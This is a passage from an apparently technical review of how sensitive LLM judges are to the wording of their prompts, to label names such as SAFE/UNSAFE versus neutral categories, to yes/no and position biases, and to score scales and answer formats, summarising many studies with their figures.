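A more controlled experiment on relevance comes from Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* They kept the rubric and the answer format identical and changed only the sentences around them, from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential. There were 15 versions, three at each of five levels of politeness, and eight judges. Most effects were small. For six of the eight judges, the average kappa with human assessors at either extreme was within about 0.02 of its value under neutral wording. (The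 rude versions also discouraged explanation, so tone was not quite the only thing that changed.)

One deferential prompt was an exception, lowering Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two versions at the same politeness level had no such effect, although an automatic classifier rated all three equally polite. Someone who tested only one deferential prompt could therefore have concluded either that politeness greatly worsens this judge's performance or that it makes no difference, depending on the version. Zhang and Li treat the drop as an effect of that particular wording.

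Such exceptions seem hard to predict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrased judge prompts and found that no wording was consistently best, and that similarity in meaning between two prompts was a poor guide to how stable the verdicts would be. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the paraphrases correlated with those ratings at least as well as the default prompts did.

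There is less evidence on longer rubrics. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score essays, summaries and other texts with an original rubric, a reworded version and a version with the criteria in reverse order. Agreement with human scores shifted more for methods that give the judge the raw rubric than for methods that first turn it into a fixed checklist and later adjust the scores to the human scale. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. Weng and colleagues tested rewritten safety policies, which raise the separate problem of whether a judge can recognize a real change in the standard.

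The lowest agreement appears in *ForestBench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of AI agents that work together. DeepSeek V4 Flash diagnosed what had gone wrong in 100 records of their work, using three versions of the rubric. Kappa between versions was only 0.13 to 0.35 for the type of structural failure, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for where the first error occurred. These figures include repeat noise, and the same judge was very noisy on coherence in JudgeSense. Without repeated runs of each rubric, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

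In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tried 27 prompts with three judges on 153 student essays. They found that the part of the prompt with the most influence differed from judge to judge. But the prompts varied in how much of the rubric they contained and how the judge was to reach its score, as well as in wording, so the results don't directly show how often rewording alone changes a verdict.

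In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu kept the rubric fixed and altered the judged answers. They negated sentences, deleted them or added irrelevant ones in answers from two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. Scores fell steeply as the share of negated sentences grew (with slopes of about −0.38 and −0.55), but irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences to lower a score by a quarter. These results are not evidence about rewording, but the test is a useful complement to rewording tests because it would detect a judge that passed them by ignoring the text entirely.

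### The objection that prompt sensitivity is an artifact

The argument mentioned earlier, that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, rests on experiments by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?* They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the prompt, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method applies rigid rules. For multiple-choice questions, for instance, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking a written answer. The other method gave an LLM judge the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched.

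On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under the rigid rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so an LLM judge isn't the only remedy.

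This is persuasive evidence about the models being tested, but here too the averages hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had three students mark a sample of answers by hand, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the argument is about the model that answers the questions and doesn't show how stable the judge is. This seems right, because Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the tested models but report no test of rewording the judge's own prompt. When they replaced the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the results hardly changed. That is reassuring about the choice of judge, but only for an easy kind of judging, since checking an answer against a known correct one leaves much less room for interpretation than rating the coherence of a summary.

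The objection could also apply to JudgeSense, which counts unreadable answers as disagreements. Unreadable answers can't explain the coherence result, because they made up less than 1% of every judge's answers on that task. They could explain some of the much smaller effects on relevance and preference, where they made up more than 5% of several judges' answers.

### What the flip rates mean for one verdict and for an average

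A user who sees only one verdict cannot subtract repeat noise, so the relevant figure is the total flip rate, which includes it. The median judge in JudgeSense changed 24% of its coherence ratings and about 10% of its factuality verdicts when the wording changed. A single coherence rating is therefore uncertain by at least a point for many summaries. Factuality verdicts are considerably more stable, although borderline items are much more likely to flip than clear ones.

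How much flipped verdicts change an average depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose a new wording flips 25 of 250 factuality verdicts. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the share of YES verdicts typically moves by about √25 ÷ 250, or 2 percentage points. If all 25 go from YES to NO, it falls by 10 points. In general, flips in random directions move the average by about √(*f* ÷ *N*), where *f* is the flip rate and *N* the number of items, so their effect shrinks as the benchmark grows. Flips that all go in one direction move it by *f*, regardless of *N*.

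*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that changes in individual verdicts can largely cancel out in the overall score. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard at temperature 0, with each question scored as a win, loss or tie. Running the same prompt again changed the outcome of 21.2% of the questions but moved the overall score by only about one point on a 100-point scale. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A prompt that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than repeat noise would explain, but moved the score by only half a point.

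Across Yorke's seven alternative prompts, the excess ranged from 3.8 to 35.0 percentage points. These prompts changed the criteria, the task description or the required output, so the figures don't estimate the effect of an equivalent rewrite. The largest values came from prompts that asked for the verdict without any reasoning. With these prompts, flips in opposite directions did not cancel out, and the score fell by about four points.

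Rewording alone can also push verdicts in one direction. Zhang and Li found that DeepSeek V4 Flash gave lower relevance scores on average when the prompt was either very rude or very deferential. The model had been more lenient than the human assessors under neutral wording, so both changes increased its agreement with them, raising kappa by about 0.05. If the model had been stricter than the assessors to begin with, the same shift would probably have lowered kappa.

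## What happens when the labels are renamed?

Renaming the answer options differs from rewording the question because the judge already associates a name such as UNSAFE with a meaning that may not match the rubric.

Researchers use the word "label" for three parts of a judge prompt. Verdict labels name the possible verdicts, such as SAFE or ACCEPTABLE, and candidate labels name the texts in a comparison, such as Response A and Response B. Authorship labels identify who produced a text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ten judges scored the same material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a 7-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" instead of another language model's.

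### Safety judges with an altered definition

The main evidence on verdict labels comes from Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026). *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* examines whether a safety judge applies the definition in its prompt or a standard it learned in training. In most benchmarks the two agree, so a judge could achieve high accuracy using either.

They tested 13 judges: ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models trained specifically to classify unsafe text. The texts were in English, French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The base definition covered five topics: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information about most of these topics counted as low severity and therefore safe, while promoting hatred or spreading false claims, for example, counted as high severity and unsafe.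 Annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each text in the team's own datasets, so Alloula and colleagues could work out the correct verdict under a new definition without asking anyone to label the texts again. They wrote two altered definitions:

- Variant A made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Variant B made any mention of the five topics unsafe, including neutral information. Even a request for self-harm support resources would be unsafe.

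On 779 requests in the four languages other than English, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under these definitions, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges made less than a third of the changes needed. Some of the 5% may also be noise between repeated runs, which Alloula and colleagues do not subtract. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Judges do follow some changes of standard, such as the move from a strict to a lenient policy that Weng and colleagues tested, but here they mostly kept their original verdicts.

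With no definition at all, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its level with the base definition, which suggests that the judges had already learned something close to that definition. A developer who tested a judge only with the base definition would see good results and could wrongly conclude that the judge was using it.

As a control, Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an absurd definition under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. On 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects, most judges were more than 95% accurate. Two of the three specialized safety judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse. The control shows that most of the judges can follow an unusual definition, although spotting a ball sport is far easier than telling neutral information about hate from support for it.

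### Replacing SAFE and UNSAFE with category numbers

Alloula and colleagues then presented the same task as plain classification. The judges sorted requests into Category 1 (formerly unsafe) and Category 2 (formerly safe), and the prompt did not mention safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the two altered definitions as before, though still fewer than they should have.

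More changes are an improvement only if they are correct, so the table below gives the average balanced accuracy, in percent, measured against the definition in the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. Each cell lists the figure for the safety prompt first, then the one for the category prompt.

| Text to be judged | Base definition | Variant A | Variant B |
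|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in four languages | 67.2 → 68.1 | 57.5 → 68.1 | 54.1 → 55.9 |
| The same requests, with a model's answers | 72.6 → 70.8 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 68.4 → 49.4 |
| English requests about new slang and events | 66.4 → 67.5 | 62.5 → 64.3 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| The same requests, with a model's answers | 65.7 → 63.8 | 66.8 → 69.0 | 62.1 → 69.4 |
| Answers from the benchmark Sorry-Bench | 78.2 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 82.7 | 73.2 → 76.9 |

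(Sorry-Bench has its own topics, so its variants alter different rules.) Under the base definition, the category prompt changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Under the altered definitions, it raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, but the median gain was only 2 points and the largest was 10.6. In one comparison accuracy fell by 19 points, to the level of guessing, so the judges may have changed many verdicts without following the new definition any better. Judges did change their verdicts twice as often, but that doubling overstates how much better they applied the rubric.

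### Why a familiar name could override the rubric

Alloula and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between two standards. During safety training, a model learns which kinds of text to call "unsafe". When a prompt gives that word a new definition, the judge combines the two standards, and the learned one often prevails. Safety training gives "Category 1" no such meaning, so the judge relies more on the written definition.

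They describe this as a form of Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief is revised in the light of new evidence:

odds of a verdict = odds from training × strength of the written definition

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training makes a judge favour UNSAFE over SAFE by 100 to 1 for a certain kind of text. A definition that calls such text safe shifts the odds towards SAFE by a factor of 20, so the judge still favours UNSAFE by 5 to 1. If the labels are instead Category 1 (unsafe) and Category 2 (safe), and training favours neither, the same definition gives odds of 20 to 1 for Category 2. On this account, the judge understands the definition equally well in both cases.

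Alloula and colleagues also put the account to a harder test by applying the sports definition to the 779 multilingual requests, 310 of which were unsafe by the base definition. None was about sport, so the correct verdict was always SAFE. Training should strongly favour UNSAFE for many of these requests, and the prompt still used that word, yet most judges returned SAFE for almost all of them. The exceptions included the Claude judges and Tiny Aya, which got between 15% and 45% wrong. A judge that ignored the sports rule and applied the base definition perfectly would have got 40% wrong.

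So the word "unsafe" does not always make a judge apply its learned standard, even to harmful text. Judges may overlook one or two altered rules in an otherwise familiar policy, whereas a rule about ball sports is clearly not an ordinary safety policy. This would also fit the weak response to variants A and B, and the experiment does not rule it out.

Nor does the experiment isolate the label names, because the category prompt differed from the safety prompt in several other ways:

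- It removed the whole idea of safety from the instructions, as well as from the names of the verdicts.
- It dropped the severity levels. The safety prompt had the judge find the severity first and derive the verdict from it, while the category prompt gave the verdict for each kind of text directly.
- It replaced a yes-or-no question with a choice of category. The original labels were in fact "YES-UNSAFE" and "NO-SAFE".

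Any of these could have made the altered rules easier to follow. Alloula and colleagues also tested three rewordings of the safety prompt that kept its definitions and answer format, and most judges' accuracy did not change. This makes it less likely that just any rewording would have had the same effect, but the three they tested did not include the changes listed above.

### Changing only the names

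Political scientists have come closer to isolating the effect of label names. They use language models to sort texts according to a codebook, which is a rubric with a definition for each category. Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposed two tests of whether a model relies on category names instead of definitions. One replaces the names with uninformative ones, and the other swaps the names between definitions.

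In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models assigned 312 news examples to 15 types of political action, such as AID, THREATEN and PROTEST. Scores run from 0 to 1. The first column gives accuracy and the other two give F1, which combines precision and recall, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

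| What the prompt contained | Original names | LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Detailed definitions | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Examples without full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

Neutral names did not help here, and they seem to have made results somewhat worse when the definitions were detailed. This is compatible with the findings for safety judges, because the codebook used words such as PROTEST in roughly their ordinary sense. The names were therefore a useful hint to what the labels meant, and without full definitions they were most of the information the models had.

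With swapped names, the models almost never gave the answer the codebook required. But the prompts partly contradicted themselves, because He and colleagues left some mentions of the original names in the instructions and definitions. The low scores therefore cannot be attributed to the familiar meanings of the names alone.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave each definition the name of another category, in ten arrangements. They then had Mistral-7B classify 1,000 documents from each of three collections.

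| Documents | Followed the new definition | Kept the original name | Chose another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The remaining answers were invalid. In all three collections, the model kept the original name more often than it followed the definition. But on two of them, most answers matched neither, so swapping the names also seems to cause other errors. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, gave fewer such answers on the protest reports but still kept the original names more often. In a smaller test with one arrangement, it kept the original name for 57% of these reports and followed the new definition for 24.5%.

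After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples that humans had labelled with the original categories, the share of answers with the original name rose by 5 to 29 percentage points, while the share that followed the new definition rose reliably in only one of six cases. Specialized safety judges get similar training, which may be why Llama Guard and Nemotron had trouble with the sports definition.

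Worked examples had a much larger effect than definitions. Mistral's F1 was about 0.02 when every name was swapped but the examples kept the original names. F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when the examples used the new names too. If a developer renames the verdicts in a rubric but leaves old examples in the prompt, the judge may therefore follow the examples.

These experiments test the effect of label names more directly than the safety study does, but they mostly use small open models and categories that have little to do with safety. None replaces the labels SAFE and UNSAFE in an otherwise unchanged safety prompt.

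### Yes, no and reversed questions

Reversing the question is another way to test whether the names of the answers affect a verdict. A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", and if it gives the same answer to both, something other than its assessment is determining the answer. The researcher also has to reverse the scoring, as Bellibatlu and colleagues learned from the first version of JudgeSense.

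Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas and varied both the direction of the question and the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. For each order, the bias is

*d* = *P*(yes to "approve") − *P*(no to "oppose")

Both answers endorse the same course of action, so *d* should be zero. A value of −1 means that the model always says no. If *d*₁ is the value with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the value with "no" printed first, the two causes separate:

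preference for the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ 2

preference for the position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a *d*₁ of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. This corresponds to answering "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first and about 75% of the time when "no" came first, regardless of the question's direction. Letting the model reason before answering moved the overall bias 0.70 closer to zero.

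Neutral labels did not remove every such preference. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no yes-no bias on the ordinary test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and balanced the letters and their order, the model endorsed a course of action 42 percentage points more often when endorsing it required the affirmative answer. The preference persisted with other pairs of symbols. It is therefore a preference for affirming, and renaming the verdicts cannot remove it.

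The direction of the bias also varies between models and tasks. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that replacing A/B answers with yes and no made five models give between 31% and 203% more negative answers in English, whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. The same correction would therefore not suit both Luna and these models.

Both experiments asked models for their own answers without a rubric, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a judge with clear criteria. Huang also tested judges on a simpler task. One model described in its own words what it would do in a dilemma, and a judge recorded which of two options the model had chosen. Giving the judge neutral labels, swapping their order or repeating the prompt never reversed a definite verdict. But the descriptions were easy to classify, since judges from two vendors agreed on 99.3%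 of them. Label names seem to matter little when the answer is plain.

### Response A and Response B

Candidate labels such as "Response A" and "Response B" carry no information about quality, so a judge comparing two equally good texts should choose each about half the time. In tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey (*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, 2025) found that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes in the labels or wording, such as switching to "(A)" and "(B)", shifted the preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Abstract identifiers such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often did not eliminate it.

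Response B is normally also the second response, so the 61% could reflect a preference for the letter, the position or both. The bias is smaller with abstract identifiers, which suggests that the label names account for part of it. If the same reduction applies to the 61% figure, the names account for between a third and two-thirds of the excess over 50%. Printing Response B first in half of the trials would separate the two effects more clearly. They may also interact, since Huang found that the same model could favour the first option with one pair of labels and the last with another.

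Telling the judge to avoid position bias does not reliably reduce it. With labels in the style of (A) and (B), the instruction increased the judge's preference for the second option by more than 5 points. It had different effects with other labels.

Padolsey links to public code but does not give the number of trials, the texts, confidence intervals or full results for each model. The number of trials matters because a test needs about 1,500 independent trials for each style of label to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 61% from one of 56%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now several generations old. The results are a good reason to check candidate labels, but not to expect the same percentages from a current judge.

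### When neutral labels help

Whether verdict labels should have neutral names depends mainly on how far the rubric departs from the labels' ordinary meaning. For example, a medical publisher might want a judge to accept frank descriptions of self-harm that a general chatbot policy would restrict. If the labels are SAFE and UNSAFE, the judge may apply the general policy instead, and neutral names could make the publisher's rubric easier to follow. Neutral names help little when the rubric uses "safe" in roughly its usual sense, and they remove a useful hint when the definitions lack detail.

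The same property is a disadvantage when the rubric contains a mistake. Suppose its author accidentally swaps the two categories for sexual violence. A judge that has to choose between SAFE and UNSAFE might still return UNSAFE, as the author intended. The names Category 1 and Category 2 don't conflict with the error, so the judge is more likely to repeat it across every text. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect information.

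However, familiar label names do little to prevent such errors. When the sports definition counted harmful requests as safe, most of the judges labeled them safe, even though the labels were still named SAFE and UNSAFE.

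## How much do the score scale, the order of the prompt and the answer format matter?

Scores are verdict labels too, but they come in a fixed order and people do arithmetic with them. A developer can change the scale's range, its number of levels, and which end is good. Researchers usually treat scores from different scales as interchangeable after converting them, so that 4 out of 5 becomes 80 out of 100. The conversion is valid only if the judge uses both scales the same way.

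### Score ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of open-ended chatbot answers. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely they could grade.

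They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences in the raters' strictness or unexplained disagreement:

ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

With *n* items and *k* raters, the estimate is

ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) ÷ (MSᵢ + (*k* − 1)MSₑ + (*k* ÷ *n*)(MSᵣ − MSₑ))

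where the three MS terms (mean squares) measure the variation between items, between raters and in what is left over. An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each item the same score. Suppose a person gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, because it ignores the judge's extra point. The ICC does not: MSᵢ is 3.33, MSᵣ is 2 and MSₑ is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 ÷ (3.33 + ½ × 2), or 0.77.

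The first column of figures below compares the average human score with the average judge score. The last two columns show how reliable each group's average was.

| Scale | ICC, humans and judges | Average gap, as a share of the scale | Reliability of humans | Reliability of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

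Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 is the best scale overall and 0 to 10 the worst. The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is too small to mean much, since with 150 items each ICC is uncertain by roughly 0.02. The drop on 0 to 10 is larger, but the human raters may have caused much of it, because they also changed scales and were least reliable on 0 to 10, where the judges were most reliable. Agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751 for the six men but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women, and the men also agreed less with one another on this scale.

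The best scale also varied by benchmark. It was 0 to 5 on four of the six and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. For the chatbot answers in MT-Bench, 0 to 10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), although it was the worst scale overall. With only 25 items per benchmark, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish a best scale for any task.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also used all 5,497 items to measure how well each judge agreed with itself across the three scales, without comparing it to humans. The average ICC was 0.949 for the toxicity of short statements and 0.958 for moral dilemmas, so the scales are nearly interchangeable on these tasks. On MT-Bench the average was only 0.740, and the ICC for Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, was 0.479.

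The MT-Bench figure looks worse than it is, partly because the judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement between scales is random variation between runs. A low ICC can also mean that the items hardly differ. On the 0-to-5 scale, the average gap between judge and human scores was smaller on MT-Bench (0.085 of the scale) than for sentence similarity (0.102), although the ICC was far lower (0.517 against 0.905). Switching scales may therefore change open-ended scores modestly, but enough to reorder answers of similar quality.

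Newer judges seem less affected. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They compared four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and converted all scores to the 1 to 7 scale. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, but most of that came from the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, toxicity scores differed by 0.07 points on average.

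The −3 to 3 scale probably misleads judges because zero suggests "neutral", while the midpoint of a toxicity scale should mean "moderately toxic". Judges using this scale rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, and longer prompts that described each level reduced the error. The usual meaning of zero conflicts with the scale much as the label SAFE conflicts with a redefined rubric.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found smaller errors with the two finer scales than with the two coarser ones (0.44 points per sentence against 0.55), which seems to contradict the advice to use 0 to 5. Rounding explains part of the difference. Their human scores were averages across 10 to 15 people, so they were mostly fractions, but the prompts for 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 specified whole numbers. Even a perfect judge would be off by about a quarter of a point after rounding. In the other study, which always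 allowed fractions, finer scales had no such advantage.

### Why an odd maximum lowers scores

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 score ranges, some deliberately strange. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on each range, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. After conversion to a 100-point scale, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Both figures include the variation that occurs when the same prompt is run again.

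The familiar ranges shifted scores less than the unusual ones. Replacing 0 to 5 with 0 to 10 moved 4.8% of scores by more than 10 points on a set of mathematics problems, but 20.0% on IFEval, a benchmark in which answers must satisfy several explicit instructions. Across all ranges, tasks that call for judgment averaged 19.9% and tasks with a checkable answer averaged 11.8%. But Arena-Hard, which consists of open-ended questions, had a lower rate (9.9%) than the competition problems in AIME (14.6%). Most Arena-Hard answers got close to full marks on the 0-to-5 scale, which may have left little room for disagreement between scales.

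The largest effect came from ranges with an awkward upper end. When asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That score presumably stood for a very good answer, but it converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0-to-5 scale, the same judge gave full marks 78.9% of the time. As a result, 81.5% of scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range were more than 10 points away from those on a 0-to-100 scale. A range of 1.3 to 2.04 is just as odd but did little harm, because the judge's most common score, 2.0, is close to the top.

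Telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. The effect may have been larger on mathematics because "fully correct" is easier to recognize than "excellent". The instruction also adds information about the scoring standard that was not in the original prompt, so it could make a judge more generous as well as more consistent.

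Judges differ widely in how much the score scale affects them. Kim and colleagues compared a 0 to 5 scale with a 0.74 to 1.48 scale on science and mathematics questions. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were usually steadier, but the smallest of three Qwen 3 models was the steadiest in that family. Writing the instructions in Korean also made GPT-5-mini less stable. On a programming benchmark, the share of its scores that moved by more than 10 points with the 0.74 to 1.48 scale rose from 19.4% to 47.4%.

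Few developers would choose a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, so these figures are best treated as a stress test. They still suggest that a judge tends to give certain familiar numbers and doesn't fully adjust them to the range, which a conversion formula cannot correct.

### Pass or fail, five levels or a hundred

Many uses of a judge require a decision, so someone has to choose a cut-off score. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 answers from 1 to 5. After the prompt changes, every score falls by one point, except the 1s, which stay the same.

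| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before the change | 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Answers after the change | 15 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

If an answer needs a 4 to pass, the number of passing answers falls from 65 to 20 after the change, so 45 verdicts flip. If it needs a 3, the number falls from 85 to 65, so only 20 flip. When every score drops by one point, the verdicts that flip are those on answers that had exactly the passing score. The most verdicts therefore flip when the cut-off is the judge's most common score.

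The rule for converting scores can even reverse a comparison between judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) lets judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1 when they check how AI agents use software tools. Reducing these scores to two verdicts left almost no relation between the old and new rankings of the judges (a rank correlation of 0.03). The conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so judges that often answered 0.5 gained the most.

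Asking for a pass-or-fail verdict from the start avoids the cut-off but loses information. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Format Is the Filter*, where three judges scored 15,406 chatbot answers, about four per question, under otherwise identical prompts. The aim was to pick the best answer to each question as training data.

| Format | Chance that two random answers tie | Questions with a tie for first place |
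|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT or REJECT | 50% to 58% | 77% to 78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24% to 30% | 60% to 66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10% to 14% | 40% to 47% |

When there is a tie for first place, the program picks the winner at random. With ACCEPT and REJECT, this happened for more than three-quarters of the questions. The 0-to-100 scale reduced ties by less than its length suggests, because the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores and mostly chose multiples of five. The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the chance of a tie, so a 14.3% chance gives about seven levels. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale had seven to ten effective levels and the 1-to-5 scale had three to four.

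When DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge, its top-scoring answer was also a top choice of an older GPT-4 judge on 50.5% of questions with two verdicts, 58.2% with five levels and 60.7% with a 0 to 100 scale. Random picks would have matched on 35.7%. More agreement with GPT-4 doesn't necessarily mean better answers, however. When Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the selected answers, they found no reliable difference between formats, though their test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

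A finer scale can also make a judge less accurate on each criterion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on the criteria of medical and scientific rubrics. They treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. The ratings were still the better training signal in seven of eight comparisons with this judge, presumably because they separated answers that true-or-false verdicts left tied. The better format therefore depends on whether the user needs a correct decision on each criterion or a ranking of answers.

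### The sexism test

The most striking result on number and letter scales comes from the Collective Intelligence Project. Padolsey had models judge the presence of sexism in the same item on both. The average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant more sexism, and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant high sexism.

Padolsey does not explain how the letters were converted to numbers. If A counted as 5, the judges rated the item 1.49 points more sexist with letters than with numbers. If A counted as 1, 3.17 corresponds to 2.83 on the numeric scale, and the gap shrinks to 1.15. The judges were more severe with letters either way, but the size of the effect depends on which conversion was used.

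The test also reversed the order of the levels. The numeric scale starts with the least sexist level and the letter scale with the most sexist, so a judge that tends to pick options near the start of a list would produce a gap in this direction. Padolsey suggests instead that models have learned from text such as product reviews that higher numbers are better, and so are less likely to give a bad text a high number. That could explain the low numeric score, but A is also the best grade at school, so by the same logic a judge should be less likely to give a sexist text an A. A fairer test would include a numeric scale on which 1 means high sexism and a letter scale on which E does.

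### Letters, Roman numerals and reversed levels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the symbols and the order of the levels separately. Their rubrics describe five levels of quality, normally numbered 1 to 5 and listed from worst to best. Some versions kept this order but replaced the numbers with letters, from E for the worst to A for the best, or with Roman numerals. Others kept the numbers but listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Five judges scored the answers at temperature 0.

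The table shows the rank correlation between judge scores and human scores on the 2,780 answers in BiGGen Bench. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the humans put the answers in the same order.

| Judge | Original | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
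| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

No change moved a correlation by more than about 0.03 on this benchmark. On FLASK, the other benchmark with human scores, the largest shift was a drop of 0.043, for Qwen3-8B with Roman numerals. Across the two benchmarks, the correlation rose in 20 of the 40 comparisons and fell in the other 20. The disruption therefore seems small and has no general direction, although Li, Dou and colleagues describe it as significant.

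The swings were larger on Vicuna Bench, where random order lowered the correlation from 0.664 to 0.514 for Qwen3-8B and raised it from 0.431 to 0.509 for DeepSeek-V3. But this benchmark has only 320 answers, and its reference scores came from GPT-4.1 instead of people.

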